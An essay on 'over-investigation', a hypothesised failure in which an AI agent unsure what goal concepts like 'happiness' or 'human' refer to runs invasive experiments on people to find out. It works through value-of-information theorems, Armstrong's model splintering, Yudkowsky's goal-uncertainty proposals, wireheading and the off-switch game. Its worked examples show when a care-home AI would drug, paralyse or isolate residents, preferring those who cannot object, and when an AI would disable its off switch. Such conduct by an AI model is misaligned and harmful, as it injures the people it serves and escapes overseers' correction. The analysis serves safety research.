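# Over-investigation: when an AI agent probes too far into what its concepts refer to

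## What it means for an agent to be unsure what its concepts refer to

Over-investigation is a possible failure of an AI agent that has a goal but does not know exactly what the goal refers to. Designers might tell such an agent to protect humans or promote happiness. If it is unsure which things count as human, or which conditions of a person count as happiness, finding out will usually help it do what they asked. It over-investigates when its way of finding out does more harm than the designers would accept for the answer, for instance when it experiments on people, dissects them or manipulates them to see how they respond. The label is descriptive rather than established. Researchers in value learning, the attempt to have machines work out what humans want instead of following a hand-written specification, have mostly raised the worry in passing.

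The harm in this definition comes from how the agent investigates. Some researchers also worry about a separate problem, which is what a machine could do with knowledge of human weaknesses, even if it gained that knowledge without harming anyone.

### A care system told to make people happy

A hypothetical residential home puts an AI system in charge of meals, medication and staff rotas, and instructs it to make the residents happy. Engineers trained the system on thousands of records of people whom nurses had marked as happy or unhappy. In almost every record, the happy people smiled, said they were satisfied when asked, and would have shown a characteristic pattern of brain activity if scanned. The system then encounters a woman with Parkinson's disease whose face barely moves but who says she is content, a man who smiles at everyone but tells his daughter on the telephone that he is miserable,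 and a resident with advanced dementia who cannot answer questions.

"Happy" could mean smiling, reporting satisfaction, or being in some brain state, and the records fit each of these about equally well. The system has a *concept* of happiness, an internal representation it uses to sort people into happy and unhappy, and the concept worked in training. But the system does not know the concept's *referent*, which is the thing in the world that the concept picks out.

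Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, treats the difficulty of defining "human happiness" as one example of how concepts in general are complicated and depend on context. If he is right, progress in getting machines to handle ordinary concepts should also help with happiness, and an agent could be unsure about "human", "harm" or "consent" in the same way.

In the standard way of representing this uncertainty, the agent holds several hypotheses about the referent and gives each a probability. The probabilities it starts with are its *prior*, and those it holds after seeing some evidence are its *posterior*. It also needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent considers better. In textbook problems the agent knows its utility function and is unsure only about the world. Here each hypothesis about the referent has its own utility function,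 and the agent weights these functions by the probabilities of their hypotheses to calculate each option's expected utility.

Take some invented numbers. The care system gives 50% to reported satisfaction, 30% to the brain state and 20% to smiling.

| Option | Utility if happiness is smiling | If it is reporting satisfaction | If it is a brain state | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
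| Better meals | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Fewer family visits | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4.8 |
| An injection that fixes the face in a smile | 10 | −2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| A euphoric drug | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4.8 |

The uncertainty doesn't affect a choice between better meals and fewer visits, because every hypothesis ranks the two the same way. But the drug, which loses narrowly to the meals on the prior, would score 6.4 and win if new evidence swapped the probabilities of the brain state and the reports. An agent that could choose the drug therefore has a reason to find out which hypothesis is right before it acts. Decision theorists call the expected gain from doing so the value of information.

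### When the markers come apart

An agent's uncertainty about what a concept refers to can go unnoticed for a long time, because the concept's markers usually occur together. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who later worked at the company Aligned AI, has studied what happens when they no longer do. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described *model splintering* as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built a goal. This may happen because the world changes or because the agent's model of it changes. He calls the response *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the concept to a setting where its old markers no longer agree.

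Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of faces. The smiling faces have "happy" written across them in large letters, and the others have "sad". An AI earns reward for images labelled "happy". At first it doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the text, because the two always match. Then it gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces, and frowning faces with "happy" written on them start to appear. The reward now has at least two possible interpretations, one based on the expression and one based on the text, and nothing in the original data favours the one people intended. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark for this situation, in which a system has to notice that the features no longer match and produce several candidates for what its reward could mean.

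Splintering happens to people's concepts as well. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Death was once defined as a stopped heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. With modern medicine they no longer always follow, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. According to the primer, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features with no single fundamental property underneath, so nearly every concept can splinter. Some cases are trivial, since a car in a new colour is still a car. An extreme case, mentioned in the introduction to a series of Alignment Forum posts also called *Concept Extrapolation*, is defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

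Armstrong has tried to formalize the idea. A world model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. For example, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, which the ideal gas law relates. A finer model describes individual atoms, and many arrangements of atoms correspond to the same pressure and temperature. One then translates between the two sets of features and compares the distributions. If there is only one type of atom, the old law follows from the finer model as a statistical regularity, so the new model is a pure refinement. With several types, the two models disagree slightly, and the old law is only an approximation. Armstrong doubts that this is the right formalism. It is general enough to make it easy to build toy cases where extrapolation succeeds, and others where there are too many options and mistakes are too harmful.

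Work with handwritten digits led to a more practical finding, that which features matter depends on the unlabelled images a system sees after training. Suppose every training image shows a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, since each curve of each digit is enough to tell the two labels apart. If the system then meets many images of a zero above a one, the useful question is whether the label follows the top or the bottom digit. If it meets images with mixed left and right halves, the question is instead which of those halves the label follows.

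For the care system, the informative residents are therefore those whose markers disagree, like the smiling man who is miserable. The experimenters gave Armstrong's classifiers their odd cases, but an agent that acts in the world can also create them. It could paralyse a resident's face and see whether she still reports satisfaction, or alter her brain chemistry and watch her smile. These would be invasive tests, meaning tests that damage, alter or coerce what they examine. Armstrong does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his point about which data are informative if the agent can also intervene.

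It is unclear how much such an agent would need to find out, but Armstrong is fairly hopeful about one part of the problem. If designers train an AI on videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits the data is that the goal is videos of that kind, and an AI that adopted it would fill the universe with them. Armstrong thinks that "actual humans being happy" ranks not far below it. He also thinks that anyone with a decent model of the world would find that hypothesis much sooner than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, and that designers could rule out the video hypothesis fairly easily, at least if the world does not change too much. He says he strongly believes this but writes, "I have not proven this result."

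If the belief is correct, an agent would start its inquiry close to the right answer and would have less reason to cut anything open. But the candidate Armstrong describes is imprecise. He speaks of clusters of "reactions, hormones" that correspond to people being happy or sad, and the care system was unsure which of the two to go by. With his belief, the system would not confuse residents with videos of them, but it still would not know what to do about the euphoric drug.

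### Words whose users do not know what they refer to

The philosophy of language gives one reason to doubt that asking people what they mean by "happy" would be enough to learn what the word refers to. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the word referred to H2O all along, because speakers used it for whatever has the same nature as the stuff in their rivers and cups. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical make-up. On his view that liquid is not water, even if nobody on either planet can tell the difference. Competent speakers can be ignorant of what their word refers to, and the way to learn more is to examine samples.

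On this view, an agent that investigates what "happiness" refers to is doing what chemists did with water, and it would even be right to give people's own definitions limited weight. Chemists destroyed the water they split into hydrogen and oxygen, but this harmed nobody. Samples of happiness are happy people, so an agent that experimented on them in the same way would harm them.

"Happiness" may also not work like "water", since it may have no hidden nature for a scan to uncover. Armstrong says that there is no "true essence" of human value to discover, and he notes that some old concepts have more than one successor. Temperature, for example, split into a quantity in physics and the felt experience of hot and cold. If happiness splits like that, people will have to decide which successor they care about, and more data about brains will not settle the choice. An agent that assumed a single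 hidden answer could go on testing people for something that is not there. Philosophers have also not settled how reference gets fixed in general. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, expresses the wish that the philosophical literature contained a method by which an AI could learn human referents from human references.

### Goals as hypotheses about something outside the agent

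The idea that a machine should treat its own goal as uncertain is older than Armstrong's work. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length proposal for designing safe AI, called it "external reference semantics". He distinguished several ways in which an AI might understand its top-level goal. Put in terms of the care system, they are:

- "I am trying to achieve whatever my concept of happiness contains." Such a system can succeed by rewriting the concept so that it contains something easy.
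- "I am trying to achieve smiles, satisfied reports and so on." Here the list is correct by definition. The system gains nothing by editing it, and for the same reason it resists when the engineers try to improve it.
- "I am trying to achieve the thing to which smiles, satisfied reports and so on are an approximation." The list is now a set of hypotheses about a referent outside the system.

Yudkowsky wanted the last reading, in which an AI regards its goals as guesses, so that the AI could accept correction. Suppose an AI is certain of three goals and its programmers want to remove one. It predicts that it will fulfil all three if it stops them but only two if it lets them proceed, so it stops them. An AI that regards its goals as guesses can instead take the programmers' action as evidence that one guess was wrong.

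In his worked example, an AI assigns a 90% prior probability to an action being "Friendly", his word for what the designers are really after. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmer says so in 72,000 of those. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer mistakenly calls it Friendly in 100 of those. If the programmer calls the action Friendly, the probability that it is Friendly rises to 72,000 divided by 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability still rises to 95.24%, because in this model programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

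The same probabilities give the AI a reason to learn. If a plan has a 90% chance of meeting the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of achieving what the designers meant. Yudkowsky noted that this discount makes no difference to most choices, because it applies equally to all the options. It matters when an action would cut the AI off from further evidence about its goal. In that case, he wrote, it is "desirable to nail down that last 10%" so that the AI can act better later.

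Uncertainty about what its concepts refer to already gives an AI the incentive behind over-investigation, although Yudkowsky presented this uncertainty as a safety feature. In his examples, the AI finds out by asking. In one imagined dialogue, it has learned to check with its programmer before turning the universe into copies of him. Asking is easy and harmless there. But a programmer's statement is useful to the AI only because it is correlated with the referent, and any other evidence with that correlation would be useful for the same reason. Yudkowsky expected a maturing AI to ask how the programmers know about Friendliness, and to limit its trust in them after noticing that people overrate their own certainty. Such an AI would have a reason to look for a better source of evidence than conversation. That last step is an inference from his premises, not something he warned about in his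 discussion of external reference.

### Brain scans, questions and experiments

By 2008 Yudkowsky had proposed such an instrument himself. *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a LessWrong post that reintroduced his essay of 23 August 2008, summarises the plan as having a computer look at human brains and deduce morality from them, because people are not clever enough to program morality by hand. The causal chain leading to the AI's goal would begin with the state of those brains. The AI might scan them neuron by neuron with nanotechnology, without destroying them, or infer their state very precisely from outward behaviour. Either way it would bypass people's own guesses about their morals, which Yudkowsky regarded as a noisy filter.

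He specified a non-destructive scan, which suggests he recognized that a scan could be destructive. But an AI that was still learning what people value would not necessarily set the same condition.

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter with a background in software testing objected that an AI should learn human values over a long training period, by asking people questions and perhaps by running experiments like those in psychology and game theory labs. The commenter saw no other way to check that a scan worked. If the machine reported that a man secretly wanted to kill his father, and he denied it, it would be unclear whether the machine had discovered something about him or had a bug. The reply was that telling an AI what we think we want it to learn is a broken plan, and that the AI's correctness has to come from theory, with tests used only to confirm the theory's assumptions.

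The commenter then tried to restate this position, suggesting that the idea might be to build an AI that is provably a good scientist, then let it design the brain scanner and run the behavioural experiments on humans that it needed to calibrate its models of the brain. People would only have to spot-check the results. The other party called this much closer, but had reservations about the word "scientist". The two had disagreed about scans and questions, but they nearly agreed on an AI that experiments on humans to learn what humans value. The restated plan put no limit on what the experiments might do to their subjects.

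Another reader objected that an AI would need something like nanotechnology to read values out of brains, so it would have very dangerous tools before it had learned the values that ought to govern their use. The reader preferred to have machines extract human norms from existing writing. Of these early remarks, this one comes closest to the worry about over-investigation, though it concerns the danger of the tools more than the motive for using them on people.

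### Wrong referents and tampered rewards

An agent can also go wrong by settling on a referent too early. In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), people train an AI on the problem of "making humans smile" and it ends up wanting to tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky later made a similar criticism of Bill Hibbard, who had suggested in 2001 that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognize and value human expressions of happiness. Hibbard, who had revised the proposal in 2004, protested. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answered that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had picked on Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

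Milder versions of this failure have occurred in real systems. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They also describe game-playing agents that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right.

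None of these systems investigated anything, because none of them represented uncertainty about its target. The obvious fix is to add that uncertainty, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 and as Armstrong's benchmark rewards. But uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to investigate, so a designer who uses it to prevent the smiley-face failure has to consider how the agent will try to resolve it.

*Wireheading* is a different failure, in which an AI manipulates its reward signal or another feedback channel and neglects what the channel was supposed to measure. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a system that is supposed to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide, measured by a network of sensors, but interferes with the sensors instead. A care system would be wireheading if it overwrote the residents' satisfaction scores. It would no longer be tracking their happiness, whereas an over-investigating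 system hurts them while trying to find out what their happiness is.

Inquiry into a goal can be hard to tell apart from tampering with it from the outside. Yudkowsky warned that a carelessly designed AI with nominally uncertain goals might pursue whatever events adjust those goals. Its apparent inquiry would then be tampering. The same act can also serve either purpose. Suppose the care system drugs a resident and then records that she says she is satisfied. If its only aim is to get satisfied reports, it has tampered with its measure and will have reason to drug her again tomorrow. If its aim was to learn whether her reports follow her brain chemistry, it has run an invasive test, and it should have less reason to repeat the dose as it becomes more certain of the answer. A system with a curiosity drive, meaning a reward for learning as such, might still move on to the next resident.

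## How uncertainty about a goal gives investigation a value

Decision theorists can put a number on the care system's reason to find out what "happiness" refers to. An agent that chooses now takes the option with the highest expected utility on its prior. An agent that makes an observation first can wait for the result, update its probabilities, and then take whichever option looks best. The value of information is the difference between what the agent expects from waiting and what it expects from choosing now:

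value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

*a* stands for an option and *e* for a possible result of the observation. P(e) is the probability the agent gives *e* beforehand. EU(a) is the option's expected utility before the observation, and EU(a | e) is its expected utility after the agent sees *e*. The formula leaves out any utility the agent loses by observing, which the agent has to subtract separately.

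With the invented utilities from the earlier table, the system's best option was better meals, worth 5. Suppose it could learn for certain which hypothesis was right. It would have a 20% chance of learning that happiness is smiling and using the injection, worth 10; a 50% chance of learning that happiness is reporting satisfaction and staying with the meals, worth 5; and a 30% chance of learning that happiness is a brain state and using the drug, worth 10. The average is 7.5, so the information is worth 2.5. The same information would be worth nothing if the system were choosing only between better meals and fewer visits.

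### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that the value of information is never negative if the evidence is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof. Let f(a, e) be the part of option *a*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is *e*. An agent that observes first can pick the best option for each result, so its expected utility is Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e). An agent that chooses now has to use one option for all the results, so its expected utility is maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e). Observing first can't lower expected utility, since the agent could still pick the same option for every result, and it raises it unless one option is best whatever the result.

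Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. A bettor can calculate a horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both calculations are correct, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer the one with more evidence. Good answered that a person who uses more evidence expects to choose better. Torsell found a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage also proved versions before Good did.

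The result can also be shown on a graph of expected utility against the probability of a hypothesis, where each option is a straight line. The best available option at each probability lies on the upper edge of these lines, and this edge sags in the middle, where the agent is least sure. Learning moves the agent's probability up or down from its prior, and the edge is on average at least as high at the new probabilities as at the prior. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this property, called convexity, to show that information never has negative value. As the title suggests, information becomes more valuable when it bears on a further decision. This matters for a concept like "happy", which would affect almost every decision the care system makes.

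Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that it is certain it will update its probabilities correctly, and that its choice doesn't make one hypothesis more likely than another. The evidence must also be free. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains that this means learning changes the agent's probabilities but not its options or its utility function. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent unsure what it observed, such as a half-smile on a stiff face, so the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive.

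Whether a test is free, in the sense Good's theorem uses, depends on the agent's own utility function. Invasive tests are usually not free, but if that function gives no weight to a resident's pain, a painful test counts as free and the theorem gives the agent no reason to hold back. This is an inference from the theorem, which Good did not apply to experiments on people.

### Learning about a goal

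The theorem concerns uncertainty about the world. When an agent is unsure of its goal, what it learns will also change how it scores its options, including the option of learning. Armstrong worked through a small case in *Cake, or death!*, a LessWrong post. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions. The first values each cake the agent gives someone at 1 and deaths at 0, while the second values each death at 1 and cakes at 0. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility function is right.

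A naive agent scores its future actions with its present mixture of the two functions, so a cake scores 0.5 and three deaths score 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths and expects a score of 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of ending up with the cake or the deaths, which averages 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, although asking carries no penalty and would tell it which function is correct.

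Armstrong corrects this by treating the right utility function as a fact about whichever world the agent is in. If the programmer says "cake", the cake is worth 1, and if the programmer says "death", the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, so the agent asks. But the corrected agent can still go wrong if it can predict that the programmer will say "cake" and its probabilities change only when it hears the answer. It then expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from keeping quiet, so it avoids the conversation. To rule this out, Armstrong requires "conservation of expected correctness", which means that no action may shift the probability of any candidate goal in a direction the agent can predict.

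Under this condition, a question about the goal works like a question about the world, so the reasoning behind Good's theorem applies to it too. This is a mixed result for designers. The flaws in Armstrong's agents gave them reasons to stay ignorant of their goals. An agent without those flaws has reason to learn its goal, but it may do more than ask questions to find out.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) also extends the theorem, to an agent that clarifies its values by noticing that what it had treated as one option could be several. Suppose the care system plans a quiet afternoon for a resident and values the plan at 5. It then notices that the resident could spend the afternoon alone or with a friend. It believes that one of these will turn out to be worth 8 and the other 2, and that the original plan was equally likely to lead to either, so the 5 was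 an average. Once the system works out which afternoon is worth 8, it can choose that one.

London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has a strictly positive expected value under two main conditions. The agent must not expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of an option on average, and it must think the finer options might differ in value. Good's result allows a gain of zero. Theirs is stronger partly because the agent gains new options as well as knowledge, and they compare the gain to the value of keeping an option open.

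The result supports the worry about over-investigation less directly. London and Mohseni have in mind an agent that reflects or talks to others, which harms nobody, and spells out commitments it already has. But the proof does not depend on how the agent learns the distinction. If it learned the difference between the two afternoons by isolating the resident until she broke down, the gain in the theorem would be the same despite the harm to her.

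### When a harmful test beats a harmless question

None of these theorems establishes how much harm an agent would accept to get an answer. An example with invented numbers, not taken from published work, shows what that amount depends on.

An agent has two hypotheses about what "happiness" refers to, which it considers equally likely, and a policy suited to each. The policy suited to the true hypothesis yields a utility of N, and the other yields nothing. A third policy, a hedge, yields 0.6N whichever hypothesis is true. If the agent had to choose now, it would hedge, since either of the other policies yields only 0.5N on average.

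The agent can also ask people what happiness is. Their answer is right 90% of the time and asking does no harm, so an agent that follows the answer expects a result of 0.9N. It can instead run an invasive test that is always right. The test raises the expected result to N but does harm worth 50, which the agent counts in full.

| N | Hedge | Ask, then act | Test, then act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
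| 100 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| 500 | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,950 |

Compared with asking, the test adds 0.1N and subtracts 50, so the agent chooses it once N is greater than 500. If the agent couldn't ask anyone, it would compare the test with the hedge and choose the test once N was greater than 125. Having a harmless source of fairly good evidence therefore makes the threshold for using the harmful one four times as high.

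The gain from the test grows with the stakes, but the number of people harmed does not, because the agent needs to learn what happiness refers to only once and can then use the answer everywhere. Suppose N is one unit for each resident the policy affects. In a home with 40 residents, the agent asks instead of running the test. If a company runs the same software in homes with 5,000 residents, the test is worth 500 more than asking, which is ten times the harm it does. An agent with wide responsibilities therefore has more reason to run invasive tests than one with narrow responsibilities, even if both care equally about the person being tested.

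Someone who judges actions only by their total consequences might say the agent is right to run the test at 5,000 residents. Designers who think nobody may be used in this way without consent would disagree. They would say the agent over-investigates, even though it has counted all the harm correctly. So over-investigation can come from a disagreement about whether benefits to many people can justify harm to a few, as well as from a mistake in the agent's arithmetic.

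The perfect test is the least realistic part of the example. If the test were right 95% of the time, its advantage over asking would fall to 0.05N and the threshold would rise to 1,000. It is also unclear how an agent could know its test's accuracy. Paralysing a resident's face might show whether she still reports satisfaction when she can't smile, but it would not show whether "happiness" refers to the satisfaction or the smiling. An agent that confused these two questions would overvalue the test.

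### Asking more people

Letting the agent ask more people reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. If three people answer independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The test's advantage then falls to 0.028N, and the threshold rises to about 1,790.

This figure is an average over two very different cases. All three people agree 73% of the time, which makes the agent so confident that it would run the test only if N were above 36,500. The other 27% of the time, they split two to one. Two opposing answers cancel out, so the agent is only as confident as if it had asked one person, and the threshold returns to 500. An agent that hears the answers before deciding will therefore be most inclined to experiment on people when they disagree, and they may well disagree about happiness.

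Repetition also helps less if people make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, if one person is wrong about what makes them happy, everyone is wrong in the same way, so the second and third answers add nothing and the threshold stays at 500. In a milder case, there is a 5% chance that everyone shares an error. Even after asking all of humanity, the agent is then at most 95% sure, and it will prefer the test once N is above 1,000.

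People could plausibly make the same errors here because they are reporting on themselves. Neth points out that people sometimes lie about their preferences, even to themselves, and many may do so for the same reasons, such as wanting to seem content or having grown up with the same ideas about a good life. An agent that suspected this would have Yudkowsky's reason for bypassing people's opinions of themselves, whether with a brain scan or an experiment. It could get some of the evidence without hurting anyone, for example by watching which activities residents return to.

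### Agents that might prefer not to learn

An agent that did not value information would have no such motive, and Neth gives several reasons why a real agent might not always value it. He gives them in criticizing a proof, based on reasoning like Good's, that an AI unsure of human preferences will let people switch it off. He also argues that an agent that values learning may still not defer to people, but his doubts about learning are more relevant here.

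Designers might build an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility theory, in which an agent can rationally refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. Similar results hold for agents that don't assign precise probabilities and dislike ambiguity.

Even agents that aim to maximize expected utility in the ordinary way can have another reason to refuse free information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would know that it is a physical machine whose updating could go wrong. Neth says that if the agent gives any nonzero probability to such a failure, it should refuse free information in at least one situation.

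These arguments undermine the guarantee that agents will always want to learn, which Neth set out to question. They do less to remove the danger of over-investigation, because an agent that usually values information could still run a harmful test. An agent that seldom wanted information would not be much better, because it would not bother to ask questions either.

Caution about risk could even make the test more attractive. In Buchak's theory, an agent values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability. Asking people leaves a 10% chance of getting nothing, so the cautious agent values it at 0.81N instead of 0.9N. The perfect test carries no such risk, so the agent still values it at N − 50. The threshold for choosing the test falls from 500 to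 about 263. The possibility of misleading evidence counts against noisy sources, and in this example the noisy source is asking people, which is harmless. Neth does not discuss this case, but it follows from the theory he cites.

### Harm that depends on an uncertain concept

So far the agent has known exactly how bad the test is. That assumption is reasonable in most problems about the value of information. An oil company, for example, knows what a test well costs even if it doesn't know whether there is oil. But an agent that is unsure what "human", "harm" or "consent" refers to may also be unsure how bad its tests are, because it needs those same concepts to judge them.

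Suppose the agent's instructions tell it not to harm humans, and it assigns a 50% chance that the test subjects count as human, independent of the question about happiness. The expected harm to humans from the test falls from 50 to 25, and the threshold falls from 500 to 250. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is 5 and the threshold is 50. In this example, being unsure what "human" refers to makes the agent more willing to harm the subjects to learn what "happiness" refers to.

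If the agent had the same doubt about everyone its policy would benefit, and either they and the test subjects all counted or none did, the expected gain would halve as well and the threshold would return to 500. The discount lowers the threshold only if the agent is surer about the beneficiaries than about the subjects. Other things being equal, such an agent would choose the subjects whose status it doubts most. In the care home, that might be the resident with advanced dementia, who also can't object.

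Uncertainty about harm can also have the opposite effect. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the test does harm of 1,000 and a 90% chance that it does harm of 50, the expected harm is 145 and the threshold rises to 1,450. Doubt is dangerous when the agent is unsure about a serious harm that its designers are sure of.

*Possible dangers of the unrestricted value learners*, a 2018 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which an AI must already know human values, or at least some safety rules, to learn those values safely. The post lists painful experiments and brain surgery among the things that could go wrong, and compares careless value learning to a witch trial. It also asks whether anyone could build a safe value learner without first solving the whole problem that the learner was supposed to help with.

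As a partial solution, the post suggests that the agent learn about basic needs, such as survival and freedom from pain, before personal preferences, such as a liking for old coins. The most dangerous learner, according to the post, is one that starts with no knowledge of either. A household robot that already knows the basic needs can learn its owner's preferences in a pleasant conversation. In terms of the worked example, this robot knows how much harm its tests would do before it decides which to run.

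A commenter on the post proposed having the agent learn all it could from books, films and the internet before it met anyone, and gave 80 to 20 odds that this would prevent significant harm later. Reading would probably teach an agent that cutting people open hurts them. It would help less with the borderline cases where an agent is most likely to discount the harm, because people's writings disagree about those cases.

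### When the agent stops investigating

An agent that values information for its use has no reason to keep investigating once further results couldn't change its choice. In the worked example, it would run the perfect test only once. It can also stop before it is certain, because it only needs to know enough to pick the right policy.

If information comes in small pieces, the agent has to compare the cost of each piece with the expected gain. London and Mohseni prove that if each refinement costs the same and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the best policy is to continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If even the first is smaller than the cost, the agent shouldn't start.

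In the worked example, suppose the agent starts with one answer, asks for more two at a time, and loses 1 unit for each pair. With N at 100, the second and third answers together add 7.2 units and the next two add 1.9. The pair after that would add less than 0.6, so the agent stops at five answers. Raising N to 1,000 makes the stakes ten times as high, but the agent stops at nine answers, less than twice as many.

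High stakes have a stronger effect on invasive tests, because they can give the agent reason to run one over a very small doubt. If the agent's remaining doubt is *d*, a perfect test is worth *d* × N. With N at one billion and a doubt of one in a million, that is 1,000, or twenty times the loss from running the test. An agent that plans for all of humanity could therefore find it worthwhile to experiment on someone to confirm what it already believes with near certainty. *Possible dangers of the unrestricted value learners* mentions a more extreme case, an AI that never finishes learning and takes over the world to continue its search for human values. A useful answer on that scale would justify a great deal of harm, but an AI that never finished would never use what it learned, so it would no longer be treating knowledge as a means.

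The agent can also reduce its need for an answer by finding a better hedge. If it found a policy that yielded 0.95N under both hypotheses, the test could add only 0.05N, and the threshold would rise to 1,000. If the policy yielded N, the test would add nothing. London and Mohseni prove that something similar can happen, though not that it always will, when an agent is torn between two values, such as honesty and compassion. By describing its options in more detail, the agent may discover one that is better on both values, and it then no longer needs to know how to weigh them. For the care system, a comfortable room and a visit from the family would probably improve smiles, reports and brain states together.

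### If there is no answer to find

These stopping rules apply only if there is a fact for the agent to learn. For some concepts there may not be one. Armstrong, for example, denies that human value has a "true essence". He told AXRP that people have pieces of values, formed in various real and imagined situations, which contradict one another when anyone tries to formalize or extend them. Two people could extend the same pieces differently without either getting a fact wrong.

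An agent that assumed its concept had a single referent would divide all of its probability among hypotheses about what that referent is. Suppose it believes that each of its tests favours the true hypothesis 90% of the time, and it stops when one of two hypotheses is three results ahead. If one hypothesis is true and the agent is right about its tests, it needs between three and four tests on average. If neither is true and each result is like a fair coin toss, it needs an average of nine. If the stakes were high enough that it waited for a lead of ten, it would need about 12 tests on average in the first case and 100 in the second, because it takes an average of *k*² tosses of a fair coin for one side to get *k* ahead.

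So the agent would harm more people than it expected to, and the extra harm would grow faster than its standard of proof. It would eventually stop, but with false confidence, because after a lead of three it would give odds of 729 to 1 in favour of an answer reached by chance. It might also notice that its results were less consistent than they should be and conclude that its tests were too crude, giving it a reason to try more invasive ones.

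The agent would do better if it allowed that the concept might have no determinate referent. If it gave this a 50% probability, and the test could not improve its choice when there was no such referent, the test's advantage over asking would halve to 0.05N and the threshold would double to 1,000. As inconsistent results came in, the agent would become more confident that there was no determinate referent, and the value of further tests would fall.

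The agent would still have to decide what to do about happiness. Armstrong lists several ways to extend a value to new situations, including relying heavily on human feedback and starting from people's views about how to settle conflicts among their own values, and he says nobody knows yet which will work best. He regards the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension, although it went well beyond what the writers of that sentence intended. The suffragettes argued for a change in how people applied the principle, and enough people came to accept it, without anyone having to discover a hidden fact about the word "men". An agent that understood "happiness" in this way would have more to learn from people's arguments about how to live than from studying their brains.

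## Whether an unsure agent defers to people or extracts the answer from them

Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that uncertainty about a goal restrains an agent. He and his colleagues argue that a machine that knows it may be wrong about what people want will let them correct it or switch it off. Such deference could prevent over-investigation, because people could stop the agent before it ran an invasive test. Critics reply that the agent can do better by getting the information out of people and then acting without them.

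Russell's group models the relationship between a human and a robot as an *assistance game*, which it first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The two share one utility function, the human's, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from what she does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as a premise of this approach that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. The premise doesn't limit how the robot may bring that behaviour about, so it covers a resident's reaction to a drug as well as her answer to a question.

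### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a very simple assistance game in which the robot can resist control. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for the human, and U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a say, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
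- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead unless U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Its incentive to wait is the difference between this and the better of its other two options:

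Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem about free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

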